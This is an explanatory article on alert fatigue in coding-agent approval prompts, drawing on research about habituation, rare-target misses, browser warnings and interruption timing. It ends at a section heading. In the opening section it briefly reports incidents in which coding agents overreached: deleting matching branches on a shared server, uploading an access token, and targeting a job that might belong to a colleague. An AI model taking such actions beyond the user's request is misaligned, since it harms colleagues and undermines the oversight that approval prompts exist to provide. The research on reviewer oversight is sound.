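# Alert fatigue and approval prompts in software development tools

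## Approval prompts in coding tools and the ways a reviewer can fail

Alert fatigue is a decline in how carefully people review alerts after they have answered many that revealed no problem. In software development, the relevant alerts are mostly approval prompts, which pause a coding agent until a person allows or rejects a proposed action. Coding agents are AI systems that write code and act on the user's computer, for example by running commands.

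After the user describes a task in ordinary language, such as repairing a failing test, a coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. One task can take dozens of these steps, and nearly all of them are harmless, but the exceptions can do serious damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of that coding agent, describes cases from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code. The agent issued a command to delete every branch on the shared server that matched a search pattern it had built, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.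 These are cases of overreach, action beyond what the user asked for, which can happen without an attacker. An approval prompt lets a person review a proposed action before the program carries it out.

### What the user sees and can answer

In Claude Code's manual mode, a routine prompt has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a shell, a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. Anthropic's documentation shows four answers below the command: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands starting with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The command `rm -rf ~` is also eight characters long, but it deletes everything in the user's home directory. `rm` removes files, `-rf` makes it descend into every folder without asking for confirmation, and the tilde stands for the home directory.

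Answering "yes" to a prompt approves one action, while "don't ask again" creates an allow rule that lets a named kind of action run without a prompt. Whoever sets a rule is therefore approving commands that the agent has not yet written. For shell commands, Claude Code saves the rule with the project and applies it in every later session there. The rule's wording determines which commands it allows. A rule for `git log *` covers only commands that display a project's history, while `git *` covers every command in the version-control program git, including those that discard work. The documentation also warns about rules for programs that launch other programs. For example, `devbox run *` would allow `devbox run rm -rf .`.

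Users can also turn off approval prompts with bypass mode, which Anthropic advises using only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host system. Recent versions still stop at `rm -rf ~` in this mode unless the user disables that check too. In auto mode, a second model checks each risky action before it runs, instead of the user. Auto mode is now the default for most interactive sessions, so a new user who wants to answer prompts generally has to choose manual mode. OpenAI's Codex similarly has an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask, and users can write rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands based on their opening words.

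Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list or search files, without asking the user. The remaining prompts concern actions that could change something, and people approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the proposed actions were safe, so judging whether people review badly requires knowing how they respond to the dangerous ones.

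### Habituation, habit, tiredness and vigilance

Approval fatigue is the usual name for reading approval prompts less carefully after answering many of them. At least four different processes could cause this decline, although the name suggests only tiredness. These processes call for different remedies.

Habituation is a weaker response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from habit, which is a learned sequence of acts that a cue sets off because those acts have served a purpose before. Habituation is involuntary and unconscious, and it weakens attention to a warning, while habit governs the behaviour that follows. A habituated developer looks at an approval prompt but takes in little of it, whereas a developer with a habit presses Enter as soon as the prompt appears, and might do so even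 with the words in plain view. On this account, changing the prompt's appearance should help against habituation but may not stop the developer from pressing Enter out of habit.

Habituation dulls a person's response only to the thing that is repeated, whereas tiredness dulls the response to everything and is relieved by rest. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) used this difference as a check in a brain-scanning experiment, where responses fell for repeated images but stayed higher for images that appeared only once. A rested developer may therefore still fail to read the day's first prompt.

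The decline of vigilance is the drop in detection over a long watch, as when a radar operator waits for a brief blip. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use signals that come and go, whereas a radiologist's image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. An approval prompt also stays in view until the developer responds. A developer who misses the danger in it had as much time as they wanted to look, so the radar operator is a poor model for the developer.

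### Rare dangers

Prevalence, the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous, affects what fraction of them reviewers miss, even when the reviewers' skill and the material stay the same. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, or low-prevalence effect.

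Expertise does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among the people who show it, along with drivers, who notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare. WBUR (2011) described a test at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where researchers slipped breast scans with known diagnoses into the radiologists' ordinary work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%. The research sitting differed from clinical work in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but lack of skill cannot explain it, because the same radiologists read the same cases.

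Reviewing approval prompts resembles searching pictures in that the reviewer sees many harmless items and a rare dangerous one, and decides when to stop looking. But reading a command is a different task from searching a picture, so none of these figures transfers directly to approval prompts.

### Leaning towards yes and being unable to tell

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate describe a reviewer better than the approval rate, which is the share of all prompts that people approve. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that the reviewer blocks or flags.

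Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are for dangerous actions. One reviewer blocks 4 of the 10 dangerous actions and 10 of the 990 safe ones. Another reviewer, who cannot tell dangerous actions from safe ones, blocks 14 prompts at random. Both have an approval rate of 98.6%, but the first catches 40% of the dangerous actions and the second catches 1.4% on average.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions of this kind, splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer separates dangerous from safe:

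d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The criterion is how suspicious the reviewer must be before blocking an action. The random reviewer has a d′ of zero, while the other has a d′ of about 2.1 and a strong tendency to approve. If the second reviewer became more suspicious but learned nothing new, the same d′ would allow a catch rate of 85%, but the reviewer would also block 15% of the safe actions, or about 150 of them. If the random reviewer blocked 15% of all actions, the catch rate would also be 15%, so more suspicion helps only a reviewer who can already tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

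In visual search, rarity seems mainly to make people less willing to say a target is present. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the decision criterion shifted with prevalence, while d′, the measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, did not. People also gave up sooner on images without a target when targets were rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes a similar typical pattern, in which both catches and false alarms fall when targets are rare.

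In a more recent study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among L shapes over 1,420 trials each, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. A quarter of the trials were followed by an on-screen question about whether the person had just been thinking about the task. Accuracy was lower when minds had wandered, and once the statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions. They conclude that wandering explains most, but not all, of the prevalence effect. The evidence linking rarity to wandering is weaker than the title suggests, and weaker than the evidence linking wandering to misses. For trials with a target, the best-fitting model left out any influence of prevalence on wandering.

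A tendency to approve lowers false alarms, but in this experiment wandering attention raised them and lowered catches. A distracted expert can therefore have the same catch and false-alarm rates as an attentive novice, so telling them apart requires an intervention.

### Three explanations of a wrong approval

A developer who approves a command that destroys a week's work may have pressed yes without reading it, after seeing hundreds of similar prompts. The developer may also have read the whole command but been unable to judge it. In `curl … | bash`, for example, the vertical bar passes whatever `curl` downloads to the shell, which runs it. A person who does not know this sees only an ordinary download.

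A reviewer can also fail because the prompt does not show what matters. The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever location the variable `VAR` holds, but the command's text does not include that location, so even an expert reading it carefully could not tell whether it would delete a scratch folder or a year of photographs. Anthropic's March account describes another case with the same problem. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. A prompt with only the job's identifier would not have shown that the job might belong to a colleague.

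Each explanation predicts that a different change will help:

- If people are not looking, alerting them should raise the catch rate, with no teaching and no new information in the prompt.
- If they cannot judge, an alert will at most make them block more of everything, while training should raise the catch rate without a matching rise in false alarms.
- If the prompt omits the deciding fact, neither will do much. Adding the fact, such as the full path of the folder or the owner of the job, should.

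The alert is the least conclusive of these tests. If the catch rate rises after an alert, inattention was at least part of the problem, but if the rate doesn't change, inattention may still be a cause. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe said that people have little voluntary control over the prevalence effect, and that telling oneself the search is important is not enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only one increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It used bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and people learned at once whether they had been right. Practice with feedback is also a kind of training, so if a developer improved after it, the earlier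 misses might have come from either inattention or ignorance.

A reviewer can also fail for several reasons at once. For example, a better prompt won't help a reviewer who doesn't read it, and even a trained reviewer can't spot a path that isn't on the screen. If an experiment fixes one cause while another still prevents the reviewer from catching the problem, it will find no effect, and researchers may wrongly rule out a real cause.

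### When ignoring a warning is rational

Approving a prompt without looking may be a sensible use of time rather than a lapse. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, then at Microsoft Research, argued that users who reject security advice are often right to do so, because an attack harms a few people while the advice takes everyone effort every day. He gave the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is 0.98 seconds per person per day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

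In Herley's notation, advice is worth following only if the burden on the user is less than Δp · H, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of harm and H is the size of the harm. Herley argues that security experts mistakenly cite the worst-case harm instead of the average and give no weight to users' effort. Herley's starkest example was the browser's certificate warning, which appears when a website cannot properly prove its identity. As far as Herley could determine, practically all such warnings were false positives, and there was no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

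The same calculation applies to approval prompts. Suppose a dangerous action takes 10 hours to repair and careful reading raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, it is worth spending up to 18 seconds reading each prompt. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the limit falls to less than a fifth of a second, which is too short to read a command. Whether skimming is reasonable therefore depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do, and the user can't see either from the prompt.

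Herley's argument is weaker for software teams than for home users. Banks usually reimbursed the fraud victims in Herley's examples, so users mostly risked losing their own time. When a developer lets an agent damage a production database, much of the loss falls on colleagues and customers, who have no say in how long the developer spends reading the prompt. Skimming can therefore be rational for the developer but leave the group worse off overall. Herley also wrote that the paper was not meant to encourage people to ignore security advice. It proposes advice that takes less effort to follow and targets the people at risk.

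A developer who approves prompts quickly may have decided that reading them carefully is not worth the time, but habituation, which is involuntary, would produce the same behaviour. A change in the stakes should help distinguish the two. On learning that the agent is now connected to the production database, a developer who skims to save time has reason to slow down, whereas a habituated one may keep responding to the familiar prompt as before.

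## Repeated security warnings in browsers, brain scans and a phone trial

Web browsers were warning people about dangerous pages long before coding agents began asking for permission, and researchers have measured how people respond. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25,405,944 security warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed during ordinary browsing between late April and early July 2013. The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics with the browsers' makers. For each kind of warning, Akhawe and Felt calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the page.

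### Click-through rates in Chrome and Firefox

Malware warnings appear before sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings before sites that try to trick people, for instance into giving away a password. Both browsers used the same Google list of suspicious sites for malware and phishing warnings. Certificate warnings, the kind that Herley criticised, made up about two-thirds of the total.

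| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox figure for certificate warnings comes from the beta version, a test release for people who want new features early.

Like an approval rate, a click-through rate does not separate wrong decisions from right ones. This matters little for malware and phishing warnings, since Akhawe and Felt considered false positives on Google's list rare enough to ignore. Firefox users therefore caught roughly 93% of the malware they were warned about, and Chrome users about 77%. The same calculation is not possible for certificate warnings, because many result from a badly configured server, which the browser usually cannot distinguish from an attack.

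These rates were lower than earlier research had suggested. Two laboratory studies of a similar Firefox certificate warning had reported click-through rates of 55% to 80%. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. People may therefore be more likely to click through prompts in a researcher's study than at their own desks.

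Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings 2.1 times as often as Firefox users, and Akhawe and Felt considered several reasons. Firefox required three clicks to get past the warning and Chrome required one, but the researchers doubted that this mattered much. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet people got past Chrome's more often. About 85% of those who opened Firefox's final certificate dialog confirmed it. The certificate warnings also looked different, with Firefox's showing a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

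Part of the gap arose because the browsers let people dismiss different warnings. Chrome did not let anyone past a certificate error on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its click-through rate left out pages where people would probably have been careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

Firefox also stored a person's decision by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, they see ten warnings and click through nine, a rate of 90%. Firefox's stored exception works much like an allow rule in a coding agent, and allow rules can likewise give two tools very different approval rates even when their users make the same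 choices.

So design made a large difference, if design includes when a warning appears and whether the browser remembers the answer. The effect of the wording and pictures is less clear, because people chose their own browsers instead of being randomly assigned one.

A comparison within Chrome gives better evidence that people took in some of the text. Chrome named the fault in the first paragraph of its certificate warning. People clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unknown issuer, 62.8% of those about a mismatched name and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox named the fault only in its final dialog, where people confirmed between 80% and 88% of the time for every fault. Akhawe and Felt concluded that the dialog explained the faults poorly, but people reached it only after two clicks towards the site, and many had probably decided by then. People rarely looked for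 more detail. They clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the sample opened Firefox's "Technical Details".

### Why the browser records only suggest fatigue

Unknown issuers caused 56% of certificate warnings in Chrome, more than any other fault. People clicked through these warnings more often than the others, and faster. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a mismatched name and 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt took the faster response to the most common warning as a sign of warning fatigue.

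This evidence is indirect because it compares different kinds of warning. A direct test would compare a person's first warning with the same person's twentieth. Akhawe and Felt could not follow individuals in the Firefox data, and most Chrome users saw too few warnings for such a comparison. The average was 3.7 certificate warnings per installed browser in about five weeks.

Users' expectations may also explain the difference in speed. A site whose certificate comes from an unknown issuer has the same fault on every visit, so a returning visitor expects the warning. An expired certificate is a surprise on a site that worked the week before. Someone who clicks quickly past a familiar fault may be relying on what they know about the site, and if the site is harmless, Herley would call the quick click rational.

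### Brain scans of people looking at warnings

A research group based mainly at Brigham Young University in Utah tried to observe habituation directly, using functional MRI to look for a weakening response in the brain. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres at the second exposure to a warning. Activity fell further with later exposures, and a news report carried by Packet Storm (2015) describes a "large overall drop" after 13 of them. The group's journal article on this work, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), reports that 25 people were scanned. In a second experiment, 80 people saw warnings on their own computers while software tracked their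 mouse movements as an indirect measure of attention.

The theory behind these experiments is that the brain forms a model of a stimulus at first sight and automatically compares later stimuli with it. A close match suppresses the response, and a mismatch restores it. Anderson, Vance and colleagues had argued in an earlier paper, *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works, not of laziness or carelessness.

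In a message to a cryptography mailing list, *fighting designs in habituation since 1883*, Böck (2015) found the scan result plausible but objected to the small number of participants. Böck also suspected that nobody had replicated the study and that the researchers had not registered their plan in advance, which makes it easier for chance findings to be published. The group later found the same decline in new samples of 15 and 22 people, which partly addresses these concerns. But these were largely the same researchers, working with young people from a university, so an independent replication would add more.

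In the 22-person experiment by Kirwan and colleagues, brain activity declined in roughly a straight line over six showings in most of the regions that responded to repetition. It rose in two regions of the default mode network, which is more active when attention drifts from the task. The researchers took this rise as a sign of increasing mind wandering, which accompanied missed targets in the visual search experiment by Dewis and colleagues.

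Warnings did not seem much less prone to this decline than ordinary software screenshots. In the brain regions that responded more strongly to warnings, the response to both declined at a similar rate. The group's earlier paper had even reported a steeper decline for warnings.

### Five days of scans

A single session cannot show whether attention returns after a break. To find out, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), scanned the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time each day for a working week. An eye tracker recorded their fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, 160 of them security warnings. Forty warnings appeared four times a day, twenty with the same look each time and twenty with a changing look. The other 100 images showed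 ordinary software, and 20 of these were new each day so that the researchers could distinguish habituation from general tiredness.

The average number of fixations per showing fell by about 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The total time people looked at an image fell by about 11%, from 2.35 to 2.08 seconds. Vance and colleagues call the drop in attention dramatic, but people still looked at the screen for about two seconds out of three.

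The participants had to rate the severity of each image, and in the appendices to the 2018 paper, Vance and colleagues report that they did so 99.8% of the time. They also rated the warnings as more severe than the ordinary software. A complete record of their answers would therefore not have revealed that their attention had declined.

Attention partly recovered overnight. When people first saw a warning on a new day, they made on average 0.37 more fixations than at its last showing the day before. Within a day, the number fell by about 0.25 with each showing, or roughly 0.76 from the first showing to the fourth. A night's break therefore restored about half of the day's decline, and the rest accumulated over the week. In the brain scans, the recovery was significant on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth. Vance and colleagues suggest leaving more time between warnings,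 but they did not test breaks longer than a day.

### Warnings that change their appearance

The researchers called the changing warnings in this experiment polymorphic, meaning that they look different each time they appear. If habituation depends on a match between the warning and the brain's model of it, a new look should weaken the match and bring attention back. The researchers had earlier tested 12 variations and kept the four that held attention best: a symbol such as an exclamation mark, a red background, a jiggling motion and a zoom that made the warning grow.

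Polymorphic warnings slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 per showing for warnings with a fixed look and by about 0.20 for polymorphic ones. Attention did not recover better overnight for the polymorphic warnings. They still had an advantage at the end of the week even though the same four variations returned every day, so a designer would not need to create a new look for every showing.

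Brain activity and eye movements do not show whether someone makes a worse decision. A person who recognises a warning at a glance can still refuse, and may refuse sooner because it is familiar. To measure decisions, the researchers needed a setting in which participants could accept something they should have rejected.

### A three-week trial on phones

In their 2018 paper, Vance and colleagues added a trial with students who used their own Android phones. The students believed the research was about how people rank apps. Every weekday for three weeks, they were asked to choose three apps from a list of ten in an online store, install them and rank them. The researchers had built the store but told the students that it was independent and that some of its apps might be dangerous.

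Before each download, the store displayed a warning with the permissions the app requested. Many were harmless, such as permission to set an alarm. The instructions told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four risky permissions before they began. The instructions also warned that anyone who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose the course credit for taking part.

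Of the 134 students who started, 102 stayed long enough to be included in the analysis. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday, or about 71 each over the three weeks, and 37% of the warnings contained a risky permission. For 55 students, the warning always looked the same apart from the permissions in it. The other 47 saw polymorphic warnings, which came in 16 versions, half of them animated.

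Both groups at first rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the unchanging warning rejected 55% and those with polymorphic warnings rejected 76%. Changing the warning's appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline, 21 of the 32 percentage points.

Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the individual decisions. For the unchanging warning, leaving out the effect of breaks, it is:

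ln(odds of rejecting a risky app) = 2.082 − 0.027n

Here n is the number of warnings the student has already seen, and the odds are the chance of rejecting the app divided by the chance of installing it. Each warning lowers the odds by about 2.7%, so over 71 warnings the predicted chance of rejecting a risky app falls from 89% to 54%. For polymorphic warnings the slope is −0.012, less than half as steep.

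The students were also more likely to reject a risky warning after a day or more without warnings, with odds about 2.2 times as high as otherwise. This only weakly supports the overnight recovery seen in the scans, because the z-value of 1.9 is significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test but narrowly misses it in a two-sided one.

The trial helps separate the possible causes of a wrong approval. The students knew which permissions were dangerous. They had passed the quiz, and at the end they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 on a seven-point scale, against 1.97 for the safe ones. The warning also stated in plain words the fact they needed to decide. Lack of skill and an uninformative prompt therefore probably don't explain the decline. The remaining explanations are that the students weren't paying attention or decided not to bother.

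The students could plausibly have decided not to bother with the warnings, because nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that this may have taught students that the warnings were empty. They answer that both groups had the same experience, yet the group with polymorphic warnings stayed much more careful. That is a good argument about the 21-point difference between the groups, but it leaves open whether the polymorphic group's 11-point drop reflects habituation, a loss of belief in the danger, or both.

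The published analysis covers only the warnings with a risky permission, so it gives a catch rate but no false-alarm rate. The polymorphic warnings may have made students better at noticing risky permissions, or only more reluctant to install anything. Changing warnings may also irritate people. Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers, told BYU News that the trick is to find variations that get attention "without being annoyed". The trial was a mild test of whether changing warnings annoy people, because it lasted three weeks and students saw fewer than five warnings a day.

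### From app permissions to agent commands

The unchanging phone warning resembles an approval prompt in that its frame stayed the same while the important content changed, just as a coding agent shows one command after another in the same box. In a 2013 online experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

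Harmless prompts may also dull the response to dangerous ones. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues called attention to generalisation, the spread of habituation from one stimulus to others that resemble it. A later paper with the same title reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning experiment in which habituation to everyday notifications carried over to security warnings. Less of it carried over when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different kind of response. Prompts for `npm test` and `rm -rf ~` normally look alike and have the same answer buttons, so this research gives some reason to expect the first to weaken attention to the second.

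The size of the effect is much harder to transfer. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would see more prompts in two days than the students saw warnings in three weeks. Extending the phone model to 300 warnings would give a 0.2% chance of rejecting a dangerous action, but that figure comes from extending a straight line far beyond its data. Vance and colleagues caution that people may habituate differently when the same number of warnings arrives in an hour instead of a day. The timing of a prompt within someone's work may also matter, but these experiments did not vary it.

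The participants were not developers either. The browser records give little evidence that technical people heed warnings more often. On Firefox, people who used Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. People with Chrome's daily test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for the standard version. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people less averse to risk. However, Linux users clicked through fewer of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did, and the researchers inferred skill from the software people used without measuring it.

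The phone trial was also easier than reviewing an agent's commands in two ways. More than a third of its warnings were dangerous, whereas dangerous commands are rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Students who rejected an app could choose another from the list, whereas a developer who rejects a command holds up work they asked for. These differences suggest that developers would catch less than the students did, but these data are not enough to estimate how much less.

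Polymorphic prompts would help only with inattention. The students could see that an app wanted to delete their photos with a moment's attention. A red background around `rm -rf "$VAR"` might make a developer look at the command again, but it would not show which folder the variable refers to or explain the command to someone who cannot read it. Vance and colleagues recommend removing routine alerts and varying the appearance of only the important ones. A coding tool could follow that advice only if it could tell which commands are important before asking.

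## The timing of an interruption: browser messages and Facebook's code analysis

An approval prompt often interrupts developers during another task. They may then answer even a new prompt poorly because of dual-task interference, the loss of performance when two tasks need the same mental resources at once. In *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, Pashler (1994) notes that people rarely notice this loss in daily life unless the tasks are demanding or physically incompatible, like typing and drinking coffee. In the laboratory, however, many pairs of easy tasks interfere drastically with each other.

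In a typical experiment, a person responds to two signals, one shortly after the other. Shortening the gap between the signals slows the second response, often by about a millisecond for each millisecond cut. One explanation is that people divide a limited mental capacity between the tasks, so each gets less. Another is that some mental operations are bottlenecks that can serve only one task at a time, so the second task has to wait. Pashler concluded that choosing an action is such a bottleneck, and that retrieving something from memory probably is too. Answering an approval prompt can require both remembering what a command does and deciding whether to allow it.

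Earlier research on interruptions mostly measured how much they harm the work they interrupt. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) instead studied how much being in the middle of a task harms people's response to the interruption. Most of the researchers came from the Brigham Young group that studied habituation.

### A warning in the middle of a memory task

In the first experiment, 24 people aged 18 to 40 answered permission warnings in a brain scanner. The warnings resembled those Chrome shows when someone installs a browser extension. Before the scan, participants learned which permissions were malicious and repeated a quiz until they classified every one correctly. They then had to reject any warning that contained a malicious permission and accept the rest.

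Each person answered 18 warnings in each of three conditions, which came in random order. In the interrupted condition, they had five seconds to memorise a seven-digit code. A warning then replaced the code for about seven seconds, and then they had to pick the code from a list. In another condition, the warning appeared only after they had picked the code. In the third, there was no code to remember.

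People who were holding a code in memory disregarded 22.9% of the warnings, meaning that they went against their training. The rate was 8.8% when the warning came after the memory task and 7.4% when there was no memory task. These two rates did not differ significantly, so waiting a few seconds for the task to end removed nearly all of the interference. The rates appear to cover all 432 warnings in each condition, including the safe ones, so they don't show whether busy people accepted more malicious requests, rejected more harmless ones, or both.

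The scans suggest that the errors occurred because the medial temporal lobe, a region that people need for recalling facts, was less active when the warning interrupted the memory task than when there was no such task. People whose activity fell more tended to make more additional errors. The fall accounted for about 27% of the variation in additional errors between people, although that estimate is rough because there were only 24 participants.

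This result complicates the distinction between inattention and lack of skill. As in the phone trial, the participants had the knowledge and information they needed, but they seem to have had trouble recalling what they knew while rehearsing a code. Similarly, a developer who knows what `curl … | bash` does might still approve it while busy.

### One Chrome message at nine moments

For the second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues recruited 856 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants took part online, using their own computers. The message came from the Chrome Cleanup Tool, which looks for unwanted software that has tampered with the browser and asks permission to remove it. The message is important but doesn't need an immediate answer.

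The participants believed they were helping to build an archive of online videos. They watched a 30-second commercial, went to a second website, entered the video's address and typed a summary of at least 25 words. They then waited ten seconds while the site appeared to process the video, and received a confirmation code that they had to enter on another page to get paid. Each person saw the Cleanup Tool message once, at one of nine randomly chosen moments.

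| When the message appeared | Share of people who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| When switching to the second website | 46.3% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74.5% |
| While typing the summary | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
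| While transferring the confirmation code | 87.2% |

Between 94 and 97 people saw the message at each moment. When it appeared mid-task, 80% ignored it, compared with 36% at the other five moments. People ignored it significantly more often at each mid-task moment than at any of the other five, even after the researchers adjusted for how long the message had been on the screen. The rates at the four mid-task moments did not differ significantly from one another, so the 87% for transferring the code may be the highest partly by chance.

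Dual-task interference plausibly explains why these moments were bad. People transferring the code had to keep it in mind, much like the participants in the scanner, and their pay depended on getting it right. People writing the summary had to recall the video and choose words. The video held people's attention while they watched it. People about to close the page had already begun the movement, and the message disappeared when the page closed. During a wait, people had nothing else to do on the page. The waits were about 20 percentage points better than the moments between tasks, perhaps because people who have just finished one step are already turning to the next.

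People who responded outside the mid-task moments moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which Jenkins and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were thinking about the message. But the main measure was whether people responded at all, so the experiment shows when people notice and answer a message, not how well they answer it. Clicking "Dismiss" counted as a response, because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message after deciding that it might itself be malware.

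Readers raised other objections in the comments on Schneier's blog post about the experiments, *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings* (2016). One reader thought the message read more like an optional recommendation than a warning, and suspected that Google's funding had influenced the research. Anthony Vance, one of the researchers, replied that the mild wording made the effect of timing more convincing. He also said that the Google grant was for other work and that the team had finished the scanner experiment before it began working with Google's engineers. Those engineers did help choose the nine moments. According to BYU's press release *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), the Cleanup Tool's developers added better timing to their planned improvements.

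The 80% figure doesn't apply to approval prompts, because a developer can't ignore one and still get the work done. The scanner experiment is a closer match, since its participants had to accept or reject a request and could be wrong, but the task was artificial and each person answered 54 warnings in about an hour.

### Bug reports at Facebook

Facebook had a similar problem with reports to its own developers. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes the company's experience with static analysis, which automatically searches code for bugs without running it. One of its tools, Infer, looks for errors such as using a value that may not exist, which can crash an app.

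At first, Infer ran once a night on all of the Facebook Android app's code and produced a list of issues. The Infer team went through the list and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives.

The team then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change for review, with a target of 15 to 20 minutes per run, and to post its reports as comments in the code review tool. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false positive rate stayed the same. Facebook had put the fix rate at around 80% in an earlier post about Infer.

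Facebook's developers gave two reasons. The first was the effort of switching context. A developer who receives a report about a different problem has to put aside the current one and reconstruct the other, whereas during review developers already have the change in mind. The second was relevance, since the person who caused an old bug may have left the company, and even someone familiar with the code may no longer work on it. A comment on a new change usually reaches the person who just wrote the faulty code.

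On how switching tasks delays work, Distefano and colleagues cite *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), for which Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. When an email alert drew people away from their work, they spent an average of nine and a half minutes on email and other diversions. Those who had responded to the alert within 15 seconds then took more than 16 minutes to get back to where they had been. They spent some of that time in other open programs, and people may have answered alerts when they wanted a break, so the alerts did not necessarily cause the whole delay. Still, returning to work from the same morning can take a quarter of an hour, which helps explain why developers left reports about old code alone.

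Facebook's change was not a controlled experiment, and it altered more than the timing. The nightly list covered bugs already in the app, whereas the comments normally covered only bugs that the new code change introduced. A developer might reasonably care less about a bug that has been there for a year without causing trouble. Correcting a code change that is still under review is also easier than starting a new one. A report outside review also competes with other work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, where an important report can get lost among unimportant ones.

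Developers fixed a smaller share of some kinds of reports, even during review. They fixed roughly 50% of Infer's reports about concurrency errors, which can arise when parts of a program run at the same time. They said they valued these reports because such errors are hard to track down.

A separate list can work for people whose job is to go through it. A report about someone else's old code doesn't interrupt a security engineer who is already looking for weaknesses. Facebook's security engineers used a list from another tool, Zoncolan, to look for them anywhere in the company's website code. In six months, that list led to action on 122 severe problems, compared with 211 from Zoncolan's checks on new changes.

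### The moment and the work in hand

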